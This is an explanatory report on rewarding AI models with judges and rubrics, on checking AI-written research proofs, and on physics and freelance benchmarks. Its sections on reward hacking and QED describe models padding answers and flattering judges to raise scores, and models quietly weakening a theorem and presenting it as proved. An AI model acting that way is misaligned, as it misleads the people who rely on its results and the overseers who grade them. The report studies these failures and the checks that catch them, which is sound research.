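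The result for mathematics conflicts with scores on GSM8K, a set of word problems with an answer key. The original model scored 79.2%, the version trained to answer directly 77.6%, and the version trained to draft and evaluate 70.6%. When the prompt asked for only the number, the thinking versions scored between 10% and 43%. The researchers note that only 2.2% of the training instructions were mathematical and that the judge could not check answers. The two comparisons used different questions, but a judge's preference was evidently a poor guide to whether the arithmetic was right.

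One of the paper's examples shows how thinking can go wrong without an answer key. Asked for the smallest dog breed, the model drafted a correct reply, the Chihuahua, with a height of 15 to 23 cm. It then evaluated the draft and suggested adding interesting facts to make the response more engaging. The final response said that exceptional specimens reach "a mere 10 inches (25 cm)", which is taller than the range in the draft. In other cases, the model drafted and evaluated several times and ended with a wrong answer or none.

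### Rewards from written criteria

When a judge gives a response one overall score, it is unclear what the score rewards. Many developers now use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have the judge decide whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for stating the right dose, 3 for advising a check-up and 2 for avoiding invented facts. A response that states the right dose, omits the check-up and invents a fact earns 5 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.5.

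When Motwani and colleagues trained models to write stories using a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising, but the quality of the stories levelled off within a few hundred steps. Their alternative, Rubric Curriculum RL, relies on the generation–verification gap, which here means that a model can recognise a good story more easily than it can write one. They first tested for this gap by having Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters pick the best of several of their own stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model.

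The method has two main parts. A frozen copy of the original model compares eight responses in pairs, and each response's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. The criteria also arrive one at a time, with a new one every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. With three criteria, a story that beats 5 of 7 rivals on the newest and 2 and 4 on the others earns:

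½ × 5/7 + ¼ × 2/7 + ¼ × 4/7 ≈ 0.57

An experiment suggested how long to train on one criterion before switching to another. When a model trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, its performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Switching criteria at that point keeps the early gain in quality and avoids some of the later decline.

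The table separates the effects of the two parts for Qwen3-4B. The story figures are win rates against the original model on the FictionBench test, and the health figures are improvements on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics.

| Training reward | Stories | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons in pairs | 69.6% | – |
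| One criterion at a time, separate scores | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| One criterion at a time, comparisons in pairs | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Comparisons mattered more for stories, where criteria are matters of taste, while adding criteria gradually mattered more for health, where a judge can more easily check whether a response lists a drug's side effects. The order of the criteria seems less important, since three random orders did at least as well on FictionBench. But on another writing test, the random orders' win rates against the original model ranged from 51% to 72%.

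Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories. Each compared 500 pairs, and together they chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with about 38% if their choices had been independent. A small model can therefore improve at writing by using its own judgement as the reward, without help from a stronger model. But the experiments evaluated finished texts, not reasoning traces, so they do not show whether the model learned to plan better or to choose better among its ideas.

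### Pleasing the judge

The main objection to all such methods is that the model learns to please the judge instead of doing the task well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias includes a preference for long responses, flattery and assurances that the response meets the criteria. Training raises the total reward, which doesn't distinguish gains in quality from gains in bias.

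Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the gain was real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models then graded the same responses. Whenever the training judge newly credited a response with meeting a criterion, the researchers checked whether all three panel models judged that criterion unmet.

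With the weak judge, the share of new credits on medical questions that were rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same types of mistake. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the responses never made, or accepted a related topic instead of the precise point.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. Using the rubric, a panel of three models preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. If both comparisons used the same prompts, the verdicts conflicted on at least 64% of them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85,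 relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but they cannot list every way an answer might mislead. Such a rubric also discourages a model from admitting it does not know, because that answer includes few of the listed facts and misses most of the reward, while a long guess may earn some of it.

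Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. In Motwani and colleagues' version of this, the win rate on stories rose from 57.5% to 65.7%, still below the 73.9% of their own method.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.
- Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training. They sample responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less probable the model finds them without it. While training helps, this difference shrinks. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time that the panel's scores peaked, although the training judge's scores were still rising.

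The annotators' verdict is the best reply to the objection, because they had no part in the training. But it covers only fiction, where an invented detail does no harm. The medical result is weaker evidence. About three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards including something, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same conflict on that test between verdicts with and without a rubric. Their panel was also made up of language models, so some of the conflict could reflect the models' bias toward shorter answers.

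### Research mathematics without a proof checker

Mathematics is a useful test case because a proof is either right or wrong, even when no program can check it. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and some recent AI results, including OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, came with such a proof. For a proof in ordinary prose, a system has to rely on the judgement of language models.

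Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, recorded in detail how such a system behaved on an open problem. Two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find the largest share of bits that can be erased with the message still getting through. The answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. In three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, they logged 51,754 observations. A different language model wrote the proofs in each run (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). The same three models reviewed each proof presented as complete, so one reviewer was always the model that had written it. The system would accept a proof only if all three approved.

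The system accepted none of the twelve proofs that reached the reviewers. Ten of them could not have been accepted, because the Claude reviewer returned an error or a reply that the program could not read, and the program recorded this as a rejection. Those ten rejections are therefore not evidence that the system was cautious. Nothing alerted the researchers to the problem while the runs were in progress.

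Gemini approved three purported proofs that the answer is 2/3, all of which GPT-5.4 rejected, and called one "mathematically rigorous, complete". If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. The proofs are probably wrong, since the researchers report no progress on the problem, but no expert examined them.

The system also kept a library of useful results, and 24 of its 93 entries came from reviews of rejected proofs. One entry states that p = 3/7, which may hold only under an assumption the reviewer was trying to refute. The entry was stored without that context, so later attempts could retrieve it as an established fact.

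Models can also satisfy a reviewer by proving a different statement from the one they were given. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did this during development of the system of the same name. They quietly added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. The proof may be valid, so a reviewer who checks only the reasoning will approve it. In this report's terms, the model fails at search because it does not prove the theorem, then fails to abstain because it does not admit this. GPT-5.5 Pro did better in the failed sum-product trial, where it identified the gap in its own argument.

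QED compares the statement in each proof with the original, word by word. Its reviewers see only the finished proof, not the reasoning that produced it, because a model that reviewed a proof in the session where it wrote it tended to accept its own arguments. Separate agents check the individual steps and the citations, which models often invented or misquoted.

With these checks, QED solved five of 18 open research problems supplied by experts, without human help. The experts considered three of the results comparable to work in established specialist journals. Of 214 proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote in this system, the reviewers accepted 17, and the experts agreed with every acceptance. With only 17 acceptances, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 16%, or higher if several of those proofs addressed the same problem.

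Stricter checking can catch more flawed proofs but also fail to verify valid ones. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested this on 21 proofs that experts had already judged. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 flawed ones. The two it missed were written in a rigorous style and contained false mathematics unfamiliar to the model. Sun's method instead makes the model rewrite every step in more detail and state where each fact comes from. If the model cannot justify a step, it does not accept the proof. This method caught all 10 flawed proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones, one of which relied on a convention of the field that the model did not know.

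The two missed proofs matter because the most a verifier can help depends mainly on how often it accepts wrong answers. Even so, QED's results show that language models can sometimes judge research proofs well enough to be useful without a formal checker.

### Physics calculations and freelance projects

The best models now rarely fail on problems with checkable answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The problems supply values for the physical quantities and require numbers instead of formulas, so that the answers can be checked. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 for less than $3 each on average. Several of its answers at first appeared wrong because the experts' solutions contained errors.

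Without web access, it solved 46. Two of the extra failures were wrongful abstentions, in which the model declared a solvable problem impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 46, with or without web access. With web access, it repeatedly reached its output limit on one problem and never gave a valid answer, although it solved that problem without the web.

Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen an interesting question and turned it into something one can calculate. In their experience, current models are poor at these earlier steps and do not readily switch to a simpler problem when the original is too hard, but the researchers did not measure either ability.

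Performance on whole projects is much lower. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance jobs and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%, although both had solved more than 90% of the physics problems.

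*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its evidence includes an experiment in which frontier agents wrote AI research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. Motwani and colleagues also say the gap has widened as developers have trained models more on verifiable tasks.

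The best evidence against a growing gap is that the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. QED's five solved problems also suggest that progress extends beyond tasks with an answer key. But whether the gap has grown depends on how well earlier agents would have done on the checkable tasks. If 98% is the current best score on the physics problems, it is now about 57 points above the freelance score. In October 2025, the difference was smaller if the best agents at the time would have solved fewer than 59% of the physics problems, and larger if they would have solved more. Nobody has reported that comparison. The physics score can hardly rise further, so more gains on freelance work will narrow this particular gap.

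The freelance scores provide little information about choice failures. An agent can fail a project because it lacks a skill, misreads the client's request or cannot use the necessary software. A failed project is a choice failure only if the agent produced an acceptable version and then delivered a worse one.

The length of a project alone can also keep scores low. Suppose a project has 30 parts, all of which must be acceptable, and the agent gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 88.4% per part, it completes about 2.5% of projects, and at 97% per part, about 40%. So a modest improvement on each part, whether from better skills, better searching or better choices about what to deliver, could account for the whole rise since 2025.
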